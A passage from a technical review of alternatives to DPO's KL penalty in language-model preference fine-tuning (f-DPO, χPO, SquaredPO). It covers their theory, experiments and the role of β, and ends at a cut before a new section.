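Researchers have fine-tuned language models with forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and α-divergences, with a mixture of KL and chi-squared, and with a nonconvex penalty called SquaredPO. Jensen-Shannon gave nearly the same results as KL, while forward KL gave more varied responses but a much worse fit to people's preferences. The mixture and SquaredPO degraded far less than DPO when training ran too long. At DPO's usual settings, none of the alternatives was clearly better than DPO.

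All these methods keep DPO's logistic outer loss and change only the score $h$. They take about as much compute to run as DPO, because each score is a function of the ratio $t = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which comes from the same four log-probabilities that DPO uses.

### Other f-divergences and the variety of responses

*Beyond Reverse KL* introduced f-DPO in 2023 because models fine-tuned by RLHF with a KL penalty tend to give less varied responses. The paper cites evidence that they also express a narrower range of political views. One cause is that the KL penalty can be small even when a policy stops giving a response entirely. If that response had probability 0.1 and the policy scales up all the others equally, the KL divergence is only 0.105. Forward KL is infinite in the same case, so a policy trained with that penalty has to keep every response.

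The first experiment used the film-review task on which Rafailov and colleagues had tested DPO. For each divergence, f-DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at the same distance from the reference model. PPO was run at four penalty strengths and again had the advantage of training on the sentiment classifier's own scores.

PPO did particularly badly with the new divergences when the experimenters applied the penalty in the usual way, by adjusting each response's reward. Suppose the trained policy is ten times less likely than the reference to give a certain response. The adjustment is +2.3β under KL, −4.3β under Jensen-Shannon and −23β under forward KL. If the policy is a hundred times less likely to give it, the adjustments are +4.6β, −64β and −461β. PPO has to learn to predict the value of responses, and these large fluctuations make that difficult. Keeping the divergence as a separate term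 in the loss worked better for Jensen-Shannon, forward KL and the α-divergences.

In a second experiment, the experimenters fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an openly available language model, on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, then generated 25 responses to each test prompt. In the table, self-BLEU measures how much the responses to one prompt overlap, so lower values mean more variety. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

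| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Accuracy appears to be the share of test pairs that the trained model orders as the labellers did. All six figures are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the test used 256 pairs. If so, KL and Jensen-Shannon differ by one pair, with 172 correct against 171. The standard error of each figure would be about 3 percentage points, so the order of the three α values means little. Forward KL's deficit of 33 pairs is too large to be chance, and its accuracy is only slightly better than random guessing.

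The α-divergences may be less accurate because of how they weight gradients, though this is a conjecture. Compared with DPO, f-DPO with an α-divergence multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the ratio of the response's current probability to its reference probability. For forward KL, this factor is $1/t$, so a preferred response that has fallen to a hundredth of its reference probability gets 100 times the weight it would get in DPO. A few such responses could dominate a training step.

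Raising the sampling temperature can also increase variety. The responses in the table were sampled at temperature 1.0. At 1.4, KL's distinct-2 rises from 0.151 to 0.657 and its self-BLEU falls from 0.880 to 0.798, which is more variety by both measures than forward KL gives at 1.0. The higher temperature doesn't change the model's accuracy on recorded pairs, but it may make the text worse.

As a separate check on quality, GPT-4 judged responses to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with follow-ups. f-DPO did about as well as PPO with the same divergence, and in some cases much better. In comparisons between divergences, GPT-4 preferred Jensen-Shannon to KL, the reverse of their order in the accuracy test. Jensen-Shannon also beat the α-divergence, which did slightly better than forward KL.

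These models were weak, however. In one comparison, GPT-4 chose the f-DPO answer, which kept repeating a sentence about ribosomes, because the PPO answer had the biology wrong. Such preferences may not hold for models that rarely make these mistakes.

The paper also proves a limit on how much fine-tuning can worsen calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. The expected calibration error can rise by at most $2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This error can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once the KL divergence reaches 1/8, a small value for whole responses. In the experiments, calibration error grew during training, but less with a larger $\beta$.

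### Why chi-squared penalises rare responses more heavily

f-DPO's main aim was variety. Chi-squared preference optimisation, or χPO, addresses overoptimisation, in which a policy's score under the learned reward keeps rising while its responses get worse. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak to prevent this when the preference data are fixed in advance.

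Their argument starts from where the data come from. Labellers compare responses that the reference policy generated, so the learned reward is accurate on average for those responses. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be its mean squared error on reward gaps under the reference. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error under another policy $\pi$ is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$, where

$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = 1 + 2 D_\chi(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_\chi = \frac12 \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2.$$

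$C(\pi)$ is called the coverage coefficient, and $D_\chi$ is half the usual chi-squared divergence. The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy. For a policy that always gives one response, it is 1 divided by that response's probability under the reference policy.

The penalty $\beta D_\chi$ grows linearly with $C$, but the possible error grows only with $\sqrt{C}$. The error minus the penalty is therefore at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta) + \beta/2$ for any policy. If $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, this limit is 0.1.

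KL does not provide this protection. With the same values, a policy that always gives a response whose reference probability is 1 in 10,000 receives a chi-squared penalty of 500 but a KL penalty of only 0.92. The learned reward for that response could be wrong by up to 10, if the range of rewards allows it, so under KL the policy could gain a lot by exploiting the error.

### Adding KL to make a direct loss

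Huang and colleagues add a KL term to chi-squared, because the direct loss needs an interior solution. The score for the sum of the two penalties is

$$h(t) = t + \log t.$$

χPO makes only one other change to DPO, which is to clip the margin. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, it replaces any margin outside $[-2R_{\max}, 2R_{\max}]$ with the nearer limit. True reward gaps never exceed $R_{\max}$, so clipping does not alter the correct margins. Clipping stops pairs with enormous ratios from dominating the loss, but a pair whose margin is beyond either limit contributes no gradient, even if the policy ranks it in the wrong order.

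With $t + \gamma \log t$ as the score, the theoretical guarantee is the same for any weight $0 < \gamma \le 1$ on the KL term. Developers who train a separate reward model and then a policy can leave the KL term out, because they don't need the direct loss.

The chi-squared term tightens the limit on how far the optimal policy can move from the reference. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy under KL can make a response up to $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as likely as it was under the reference. Under the mixture, the limit is 11 times.

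Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. The reference policy gives A probability 0.5 and, in a version with 100 comparisons, gives B and C probability 0.005 each. There is about a 13% chance that neither B nor C appears in the data. If neither does, the comparisons can't distinguish the true rewards from a version with the rewards of B and C swapped.

| | A | B | C | D | Average true reward |
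|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Learned reward | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.490 | 0.255 |
| KL, β = 0.1 | 0.401 | 0.000 | 0.596 | 0.003 | 0.201 |
| KL, β = 0.22 | 0.834 | 0.001 | 0.081 | 0.084 | 0.418 |
| Mixture, β = 0.1 | 0.934 | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.467 |

No method can identify B as the best response from these data, but a good method should at least learn to answer A, which would earn 0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, the KL policy gives the worthless response C most of the time and does worse than the reference. The mixture gives C only 2.9% of the time.

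A stronger KL penalty fixes most of the problem here. At the best $\beta$ for KL, about 0.22, the policy falls 0.08 short of always answering A, compared with 0.02 for the mixture at its best $\beta$ of about 0.07. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which no value of $\beta$ works well for DPO. They also prove that adding a supervised fine-tuning loss to DPO, which several earlier papers proposed, doesn't solve the problem in general.

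### What the guarantee for χPO covers

The main theorem compares the policy that χPO learns, $\hat\pi$, with any other policy $\pi'$. Let $J$ be a policy's average true reward. Leaving out constant factors, the theorem says that with high probability

$$J(\pi') - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \varepsilon \sqrt{C(\pi')} + \beta\, C(\pi') + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

The second term is large when the penalty is too strong, and the third is large when it is too weak. The error $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. With the best choice of $\beta$, the shortfall is proportional to $\sqrt{C(\pi')/n}$.

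Theorists call this a single-policy guarantee because it depends only on how well the data cover the policy $\pi'$. The guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, even when the data cover a good policy well.

For whole texts, the guarantee is not useful for a policy that always gives the same response, because $C$ would be extremely large. It is more useful for policies whose responses stay varied. For example, if $\pi'$ draws ten responses from the reference and returns the best, no response can be more than ten times as likely as under the reference, so $C(\pi')$ is at most 10, however long the texts are.

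The result requires that the model can represent the optimal policy for the mixed penalty and that the margins it can express are bounded. Its constant factor grows as $e^{2R_{\max}}$, which is about 7 for rewards up to 1 and 22,000 for rewards up to 5. Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley-Terry model and note that earlier analyses have it too. The best $\beta$ depends on the coverage of a policy that nobody knows in advance, and they write that it is unclear how to choose $\beta$ from data.

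The guarantee also depends on people having consistent rewards. If preferences can be cyclic, a natural goal is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee for this goal, because good data coverage of the best policy isn't enough. They construct two sets of preferences such that any algorithm leaves a gap of at least 1/8 on one of them, no matter how many comparisons it has. They propose a version of χPO that plays against itself over many rounds. Its guarantee requires that, for every policy, the data cover some opposing policy that does nearly as well against it as the best opponent.

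### χPO on a summarisation task

The experiments compare χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with preferences between summaries. The reference policy was a one-billion-parameter Pythia model already trained to write summaries. GPT-4o judged each trained model's summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

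| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

The two methods are indistinguishable in the first row, which is the standard setting for DPO. χPO does better when training lasts longer or the penalty is weaker. At $\beta = 0.005$, DPO loses nearly every comparison after four epochs, while χPO still wins about half. Long training also hurts χPO, whose win rate at $\beta = 0.05$ falls by more than 8 points between one epoch and four.

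The results support the claim that χPO is more robust, but they don't show that it can produce a better model. Each method did best after a single epoch at $\beta = 0.05$, and the difference between those two results, 0.7 points, is well within the margin of error.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses the same two penalties in a method that learns from ratings as well as preferences. A pair of ratings indicates how much better one response is than the other, which a preference alone does not. This extra information concerns the reward gap, so the role of the penalty does not change.

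### SquaredPO and a score that falls again

Pipano and colleagues designed SquaredPO to limit probability displacement, the tendency of DPO to make even the preferred responses less likely. It uses the nonconvex penalty described earlier, with $f(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$ and the score

$$h(t) = \frac{\log t}{t}.$$

Multiplying this by $\beta$ gives DPO's score with an adjustable penalty strength of $\beta/t$. When a response loses probability, $t$ falls and the penalty on that response gets stronger. Pipano and colleagues' code caps $1/t$ at $e^{50}$ to prevent numerical overflow.

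| Ratio $t$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | $e$ | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO score, $\log t$ | −2.30 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| SquaredPO score, $(\log t)/t$ | −23.03 | −1.39 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

The SquaredPO score peaks at $t = e$, about 2.72. Beyond that point, the implied reward falls as a response becomes more likely. For example, a response that has become 100 times as likely gets a slightly lower implied reward than one that has become 5% more likely.

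The gradients also change direction at the peak. If a preferred response passes the peak, the loss pushes its probability back down, which might usefully limit how far it rises. But the loss pushes a rejected response's probability further up once it passes the peak, because that now lowers its score. This upward push is at most 0.14 times as strong as DPO's downward push for the same margin.

For whole texts, the peak is very close to the starting point. A 100-token summary reaches it when the probability of each token rises by an average of 1%. Measurements by Pipano and colleagues suggest that most preferred responses didn't reach the peak, since their probabilities still tended to fall in training, though less than under DPO. The experiments therefore mainly tested the part of the curve where the score rises with probability, and they provide little evidence about what happens beyond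 the peak.

The peak's height of $1/e$ also limits the reward a response can gain. At $\beta = 0.01$, the value used in the experiments, raising a preferred response's probability adds at most 0.0037 to the margin, so almost all of a large margin has to come from making the rejected response less likely.

### SquaredPO on Llama-3-8B

Pipano and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. GPT-4 then compared the fine-tuned model's summaries of 512 held-out posts with the original model's summaries.

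| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 ± 0.7% | 51.2 ± 0.8% | 51.8 ± 1.0% |
| 2 | 50.6 ± 1.1% | 48.9 ± 1.1% | 45.0 ± 1.1% |
| 4 | 51.0 ± 0.7% | 48.3 ± 1.1% | 34.7 ± 1.3% |

As in the χPO experiments, DPO got much worse with longer training and χPO got only slightly worse. SquaredPO didn't get worse. But the win rates compare each model with the model before training, so a method that changed nothing would score 50% after every epoch, and the best figure in the table is 51.8%. The results show that SquaredPO avoids damage, but they give little evidence that it learned what people want from a summary.

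The models trained for one epoch were also evaluated on two general benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2, a GPT-4 model compares their answers to 805 prompts with those of a strong baseline, and one version of the score corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. MT-Bench scores answers out of 10.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SquaredPO | 29.2 ± 0.4% | 24.5 ± 0.3% | 7.924 |
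| χPO | 29.3 ± 0.6% | 24.3 ± 0.4% | 7.900 |
| DPO | 29.6 ± 0.4% | 24.8 ± 0.4% | 7.925 |

The differences are too small to separate the methods. All three models were trained only on summaries, so these tests mainly measure whether training harmed their other abilities. Pipano and colleagues used settings that are standard for DPO and didn't tune them for their own method, SquaredPO. They suggest that with better settings SquaredPO might overtake DPO in the first epoch, but this hasn't been tested.

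### Equal values of β are not equal penalties

Most of these experiments give every method the same $\beta$, which is unfair because the same $\beta$ can produce penalties of different strengths. Near the reference, the strength of an f-divergence penalty is $\beta$ times $f''(1)$, the curvature of $f$ at a ratio of 1. This curvature is 1 for KL, forward KL, the α-divergences and SquaredPO, ½ for Jensen-Shannon, and 2 for the mixture of KL and chi-squared used in χPO. For small changes from the reference, χPO at $\beta = 0.05$ therefore corresponds to DPO at $\beta = 0.1$.

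For the three responses from earlier sections, with reference probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and rewards (2, 1, 0), the mixture gives the optimal policy (0.666, 0.246, 0.088) at $\beta = 1$. KL gives (0.784, 0.173, 0.042) at the same $\beta$. At $\beta = 2$, KL gives (0.662, 0.241, 0.097), which is almost the same as the mixture's policy at $\beta = 1$.

For large changes, no single conversion works, because the penalties resist different kinds of movement. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has to bring a pair to a margin of 1. It can raise the probability of the preferred response or lower that of the rejected one. The table shows how far each probability would have to move if the other stayed at its reference value.

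| Penalty | Preferred response rises to | Rejected response falls to |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 22,026 times its reference probability | 0.000045 of its reference probability |
| Jensen-Shannon | Impossible | 0.000023 |
| α = 0.5 | Impossible | 0.028 |
| Forward KL | Impossible | 0.091 |
| KL plus chi-squared | 8.8 times | 0.00012 |
| SquaredPO | Impossible | 0.175 |

The mixture reaches the target with a small rise in the preferred response's likelihood, but it lets the rejected response's likelihood fall almost as far as DPO does. SquaredPO and forward KL reach the target with a modest fall in the rejected response's likelihood. This difference may explain why SquaredPO outlasted χPO on Llama-3-8B, where DPO mainly made responses less likely.

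A larger $\beta$ alone probably would not let DPO match χPO. After four epochs, χPO at $\beta = 0.005$ won 51.6% of comparisons, while DPO at $\beta = 0.05$ won 38.0%, even though DPO's penalty was five times as strong near the reference after allowing for the higher curvature of χPO's mixed penalty. χPO's advantage therefore probably comes from how the mixed penalty treats larger changes. The SquaredPO experiments used only one value of $\beta$, so they don't show whether DPO with a larger $\beta$ would do as well.

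The studies also differ in ways that prevent a ranking of the penalties across them.

| Method | Starting model | Preference data | Values of $\beta$ | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-DPO | Pythia 2.8B | Helpful and harmless answers | One result for each divergence | Accuracy on pairs, variety, GPT-4 |
| χPO | Pythia 1B, trained to summarise | TL;DR summaries | 0.05 and 0.005 | Win rate against a baseline, judged by GPT-4o |
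| SquaredPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TL;DR summaries | 0.01 | Win rate against the original model, and general tests |

χPO's best win rate is 56.5% in one study and 51.2% in the other, but the opponents were different and so were the starting models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through preference training and could summarise well, which left less room for improvement. Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon have no results on summaries, and neither χPO nor SquaredPO has results for the variety of its responses. In all three studies, the judgements of new text came only from AI models, which may not share people's tastes. The largest model has 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might overfit the same data faster or slower.

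Comparing the penalties themselves requires tuning $\beta$ and the length of training separately for each one, then plotting quality against distance from the reference. Tang and colleagues did this for different outer losses and found that most of the apparent differences disappeared.

### Training that collects new preferences

The methods above learn from comparisons collected in advance. Online RLHF collects new comparisons as the policy changes, so labellers can correct a mistaken reward before the policy exploits it for long. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) develops a theory of this process for f-divergences in general, with two strategies for choosing which responses to compare.

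One strategy is optimistic, meaning it favours responses whose rewards are still uncertain. In each round, the algorithm samples a prompt and draws one response from the current policy and one from the previous round's policy. The paper measures success by regret, which is each policy's shortfall from the best one, summed over all rounds. It proves that regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, for any $f$ that meets its conditions. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles a logarithmic bound but multiplies a square-root bound by about 32.

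Researchers had already proved a bound of this order for KL, so the other divergences match it on this measure. The paper defines the shortfall separately for each $f$, so the bound describes how quickly training approaches the best policy for a given penalty. It doesn't show which penalty's best policy people would prefer.

The theory also assumes that the algorithm explores as intended, but *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) shows that existing methods often don't. These methods add a bonus to the reward to encourage exploration. Under a KL or α-divergence penalty, the bonus favours responses to which the reference model already assigns high probability, so the policy neglects uncertain ones. The paper proposes a different bonus to correct this.

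Less is known about online training when preferences can be cyclic. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues point out that guarantees of fast learning in this setting have depended heavily on KL. To study other penalties, they restrict how preferences can depend on the two responses' features, but still allow cycles.

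## Do the equivalences survive finite data and real language models?

The equivalences hold only partly. The derivations compare the optimal solutions of two problems, assuming unlimited preference comparisons, data that cover every response and a model that can represent the optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. The DPO loss can then have many solutions, some of them far from the reference policy, which the KL penalty was meant to prevent.

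### What the derivations take for granted

A margin can match the reward gap only if there are enough labels to estimate the gap. If $n$ people label the same pair and the true gap is $g$, the logistic loss estimates it with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n\,\sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)}$. With 100 labels, this is 0.23 for a gap of 1 and 1.2 for a gap of 5, where nearly all the labels agree. DPO divides the estimated gap by $\beta$ to get the difference in log-ratios, so at $\beta = 0.1$ an error of 0.23 in the reward gap changes the relative probability of the two responses by a factor of nearly ten. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so the model has to generalise from one prompt to another.

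The comparisons also have to cover the responses that the trained policy might give, but a dataset typically contains only two of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt.

The third condition is that the model can represent the optimal policy. Take the three responses from earlier sections, with reference probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), rewards (2, 1, 0) and $\beta = 1$. Suppose the model can't tell B from C, so it always changes their probabilities by the same factor. Among the policies it can represent, the best one for the RLHF objective gives A a probability of 0.802. The DPO solution depends on which pairs the labellers compared:

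| Comparisons involving A | Probability of A under DPO |
|---|---|
| 90% with B, 10% with C | 0.746 |
| 50% with B, 50% with C | 0.806 |
| 10% with B, 90% with C | 0.866 |

The RLHF objective weights B and C by their reference probabilities, while the DPO loss weights them by how often they appear in the data. A model that could treat B and C differently would give A the correct probability of 0.784 for any mix of comparisons that linked all three responses.

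### A penalty on recorded responses gives the same loss

Coverage is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Pipano and colleagues show what can happen without it by changing the RLHF objective. They keep the reward term but apply the penalty only to the set $S$ of responses that the dataset contains for the prompt:

$$\max_\pi\; \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_{y \in S} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right).$$

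This is a poor objective for fine-tuning because it does not penalise moving probability to a response outside $S$. But Pipano and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that it leads to the same direct loss as the full penalty, for any $f$ that guarantees an interior solution.

The proof applies the general method from the DPO derivation to the two responses in a recorded pair. Both have positive probability at the optimum, so the equation linking their rewards to their probabilities is the same as under the full penalty, and so are the margin and the loss.

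The two objectives can still have very different optimal policies. In the example, suppose labellers compared only B with C and never saw A.

| Policy | A | B | C | Margin of B over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Optimum with KL on all responses | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 | 1 |
| Optimum with KL terms for B and C only | 0.949 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 1 |
| Another policy with the same margin | 0.100 | 0.723 | 0.177 | 1 |

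If the labellers follow Bradley-Terry, the last three policies all minimise the DPO loss, because the data fix the ratio of B's probability to C's but not their total. The starting point, the optimiser and how the network generalises determine which of these policies a developer gets.

### Does this explain why preferred responses become less likely?

In the third row of the table, B and C have both lost most of their probability, even though B won most of its comparisons. SquaredPO was designed to limit this probability displacement, and Pipano and colleagues use the restricted objective to explain it.

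Their Lemma 2 assumes that $f$ has a single lowest point, at some ratio $c$ no greater than 1, and that no recorded response has a higher reward than the best unrecorded one. Under these assumptions, every optimal policy of the restricted problem gives each recorded response at most $c$ times its reference probability. If a recorded response had more, moving the excess to the best unrecorded response would reduce the penalty without lowering the expected reward.

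For KL, $f(t) = t \log t$ is lowest at $t = 1/e$, so every recorded response falls to 37% of its reference probability or less. The corresponding limit is 57% for χPO's mixture of KL and chi-squared, and 100% for SquaredPO. Pipano and colleagues call a penalty "displacement-resistant" if its $f$ is lowest at 1 or above. They prove that this condition is necessary to avoid the forced fall in the restricted problem, but not that it is sufficient.

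They consider the assumption about rewards mild, because a dataset contains so few of the possible responses that a better one almost certainly exists outside it. This is plausible for whole texts, but the assumption can fail when there are few options. If labellers had compared only A and B, the unrecorded response would be C, which has the lowest reward. The restricted optimum would then be (0.819, 0.181, 0), and A would become more likely.

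A bigger difficulty is that the limit depends on how the penalty is written. Adding a multiple of $t - 1$ to $f$ doesn't change an f-divergence over all responses, because both policies' probabilities sum to one. It doesn't change the direct loss either, because it adds the same constant to every score. KL can therefore use $f(t) = t \log t - t + 1$, which is lowest at $t = 1$, instead of $t \log t$. This changes the restricted optimum in the example from (0.949, 0.041, 0.010) to (0.863, 0.110, 0.027), and Lemma 2 then implies only that recorded responses don't become more likely. Whether DPO passes the test for displacement resistance also depends on which of these two versions of $f$ is used, although the loss is identical.

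The lemma therefore doesn't show that DPO training reduces probabilities to 1/e of their starting values, and the position of the lowest point alone isn't enough to rank methods by how much displacement they cause.

Pipano and colleagues also measured the effect in their four-epoch DPO run with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the TL;DR summaries. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became less likely again in each of the next three. The figure was 35.57% for a much smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. SquaredPO reduced the two figures to 4.21% and 1.64%. The difference between the two settings suggests that displacement depends heavily on the model and data, not only on the loss. The measurements don't show where the lost probability went, so they don't test the lemma's account of it moving to unrecorded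 responses with higher rewards.

### What replaces KL near the reference

Tang and colleagues approach the same problem by asking what penalty the direct loss applies during training. Let $\rho$ be the log-ratio of the preferred response minus the log-ratio of the rejected one, so that the margin is $\beta\rho$. At the start of training $\rho$ is zero for every pair. While it stays small, a Taylor expansion approximates any smooth outer loss:

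$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\Phi(\beta\rho)\big] \approx \Phi(0) + \Phi'(0)\,\beta\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho] + \frac{\Phi''(0)\,\beta^2}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\rho^2\big].$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that the recorded pairs come from. Tang and colleagues require $\Phi'(0)$ to be negative, so the middle term rewards the policy for favouring the preferred responses. The last term acts as the regulariser by penalising squared differences between log-ratios.

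This is why every smooth outer loss starts out like IPO's squared loss, with a relative penalty strength of $|\Phi''(0)/\Phi'(0)|$. For example, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ starts out like the squared loss $(b\rho - 1)^2$ at $b = 0.05$. The similarity doesn't last until the end of training. The quadratic approximation to the logistic loss reaches its minimum at a margin of 2, where the true loss is still falling with a slope of −0.12.

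The squared term in the direct loss uses responses from the dataset, whereas KL depends on responses from the current policy. Tang and colleagues show that the KL divergence has the same gradient as a squared log-ratio term on responses drawn from the current policy, provided the sampling distribution is held fixed during differentiation. KL therefore penalises changes in the probabilities of responses the policy now tends to write, while the direct loss's squared term penalises changes in the probabilities of recorded responses.

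The squared term can be zero even when the KL divergence is not, as in the example where labellers compared only B and C. Suppose the policy cuts both of their probabilities to a tenth and gives the rest to A, resulting in (0.95, 0.03, 0.02). The log-ratios of B and C are still equal, so the squared term is zero, but the KL divergence from the reference is 0.49. A zero squared term implies only that the policy matches the reference up to a common factor on the responses in the data, because $\rho$ is a difference of log-ratios. Tang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the two are equal on all those responses.

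Minimising the squared term can also fail to minimise the KL divergence even when the data cover the whole output space. Tang and colleagues built an example in which the reference and the data distribution are both mixtures of three Gaussians, and the policy is the reference shifted by a distance $c$. The squared term and the KL divergence are both zero at $c = 0$, but the squared term also has local minima at values of $c$ far from zero. Gradient descent on the squared term could therefore stop while the KL divergence is still large.

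Tang and colleagues tested how closely the two quantities agree for a language model by training summarisation models with different outer losses and values of $\beta$, and recording both quantities during training. With a large $\beta$, the model stayed near the reference and the two rose and fell together. The relationship became much weaker with a small $\beta$, where the squared term grew quickly.

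Even in the region where they agreed, KL ranged from about 0.3 to 32, while the squared term ranged from about 0.03 to 3. Tang and colleagues describe this as KL varying ten times as much and suggest that it could make training unstable. KL's absolute change was about ten times as large, but both quantities grew about a hundredfold, so their relative change was about the same. The results support using the direct loss to limit KL for small departures from the reference, but not after the model has moved a long way.

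Tang and colleagues also found that $\beta$ alone doesn't determine how far a model moves. A longer run with a stronger penalty could reach about the same KL divergence and win rate as a shorter run with a weaker one. In the derivation, by contrast, $\beta$ determines the final policy and training time plays no part.

### $\beta$ also sets the speed of training

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, argues that $\beta$ does two jobs in the DPO loss. It sets the size of the log-ratio gap that matches a given preference, and it multiplies the gradient. The slope of the loss with respect to $\rho$ is

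$$-\beta\, \sigma(-\beta\rho),$$

which is $-\beta/2$ at the start of training. Halving $\beta$ is supposed to let the policy move further from the reference, but it also halves the first training step under plain gradient descent.

Kruzhilov tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, with plain stochastic gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. Across a 20-fold range of $\beta$, the size of the initial gradient divided by $\beta$ stayed constant to within about 2%. At the smallest values of $\beta$, the model barely moved from the reference. Of the four values tested, an intermediate one, $\beta = 0.002$, moved the model furthest, with a KL divergence per token of 0.83, compared with 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$.

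A simple model of when training stops accounts for this pattern. If a pair has only one label, the logistic loss has no finite minimum, and the log-ratio gap keeps growing until the updates become negligible. Suppose this happens when the slope falls below some tolerance $\delta$. Solving $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho) = \delta$ gives

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\delta} - 1\right) \quad \text{for } \beta > 2\delta.$$

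If $\beta$ is below $2\delta$, the slope is under the tolerance from the start and training changes nothing. The gap is largest at $\beta \approx 4.6\,\delta$. Kruzhilov estimates $\delta$ at about 0.0006 for these runs, so the largest gap should occur near $\beta = 0.0028$. Relative to that maximum, the formula predicts a gap of 91% at $\beta = 0.002$, 59% at 0.01 and 11% at 0.1. The measured results had roughly this shape, but Kruzhilov chose $\delta$ to fit them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

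Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each step by the size of recent gradients, hide much of this effect, but Kruzhilov still saw it with AdamW at very small $\beta$. Developers can also compensate by changing the learning rate. The effect influences which policy a training run reaches, though it doesn't change the optimum of the DPO loss.

It also makes loss values hard to compare. The DPO loss depends only on the product $\beta\rho$, so a run with $\beta = 0.1$ and a gap of 10 has the same loss, 0.313, as a run with $\beta = 0.01$ and a gap of 100. Kruzhilov reports pairs of runs whose loss curves are nearly identical but whose KL divergences differ several-fold, and proposes a rescaled loss with the same optimum whose gradient no longer contains the factor $\beta$. Dividing the DPO loss by $\beta$ does this, so the slope at the start is −½ for any $\beta$.

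The choice of penalty also affects training speed. At the same $\beta$, the first gradient in χPO is twice as large as in DPO because of the difference in curvature described earlier. In a short run, part of any difference in results between penalties may therefore come from step size.

The meaning of $\beta$ is also ambiguous. The usual derivation assumes that when two responses differ in reward by 1, labellers prefer the better one 73% of the time. If labellers are less consistent, and prefer the better response with probability $\sigma(g/s)$ when the reward gap is $g$, the correct coefficient in the DPO loss is the penalty strength divided by $s$. A coefficient of 0.05 could then mean a penalty strength of 0.05 with $s = 1$, or 0.1 with $s = 2$. We can't tell which from preference labels, because multiplying all the rewards and $s$ by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged.

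### Does a low loss mean a correct ranking?

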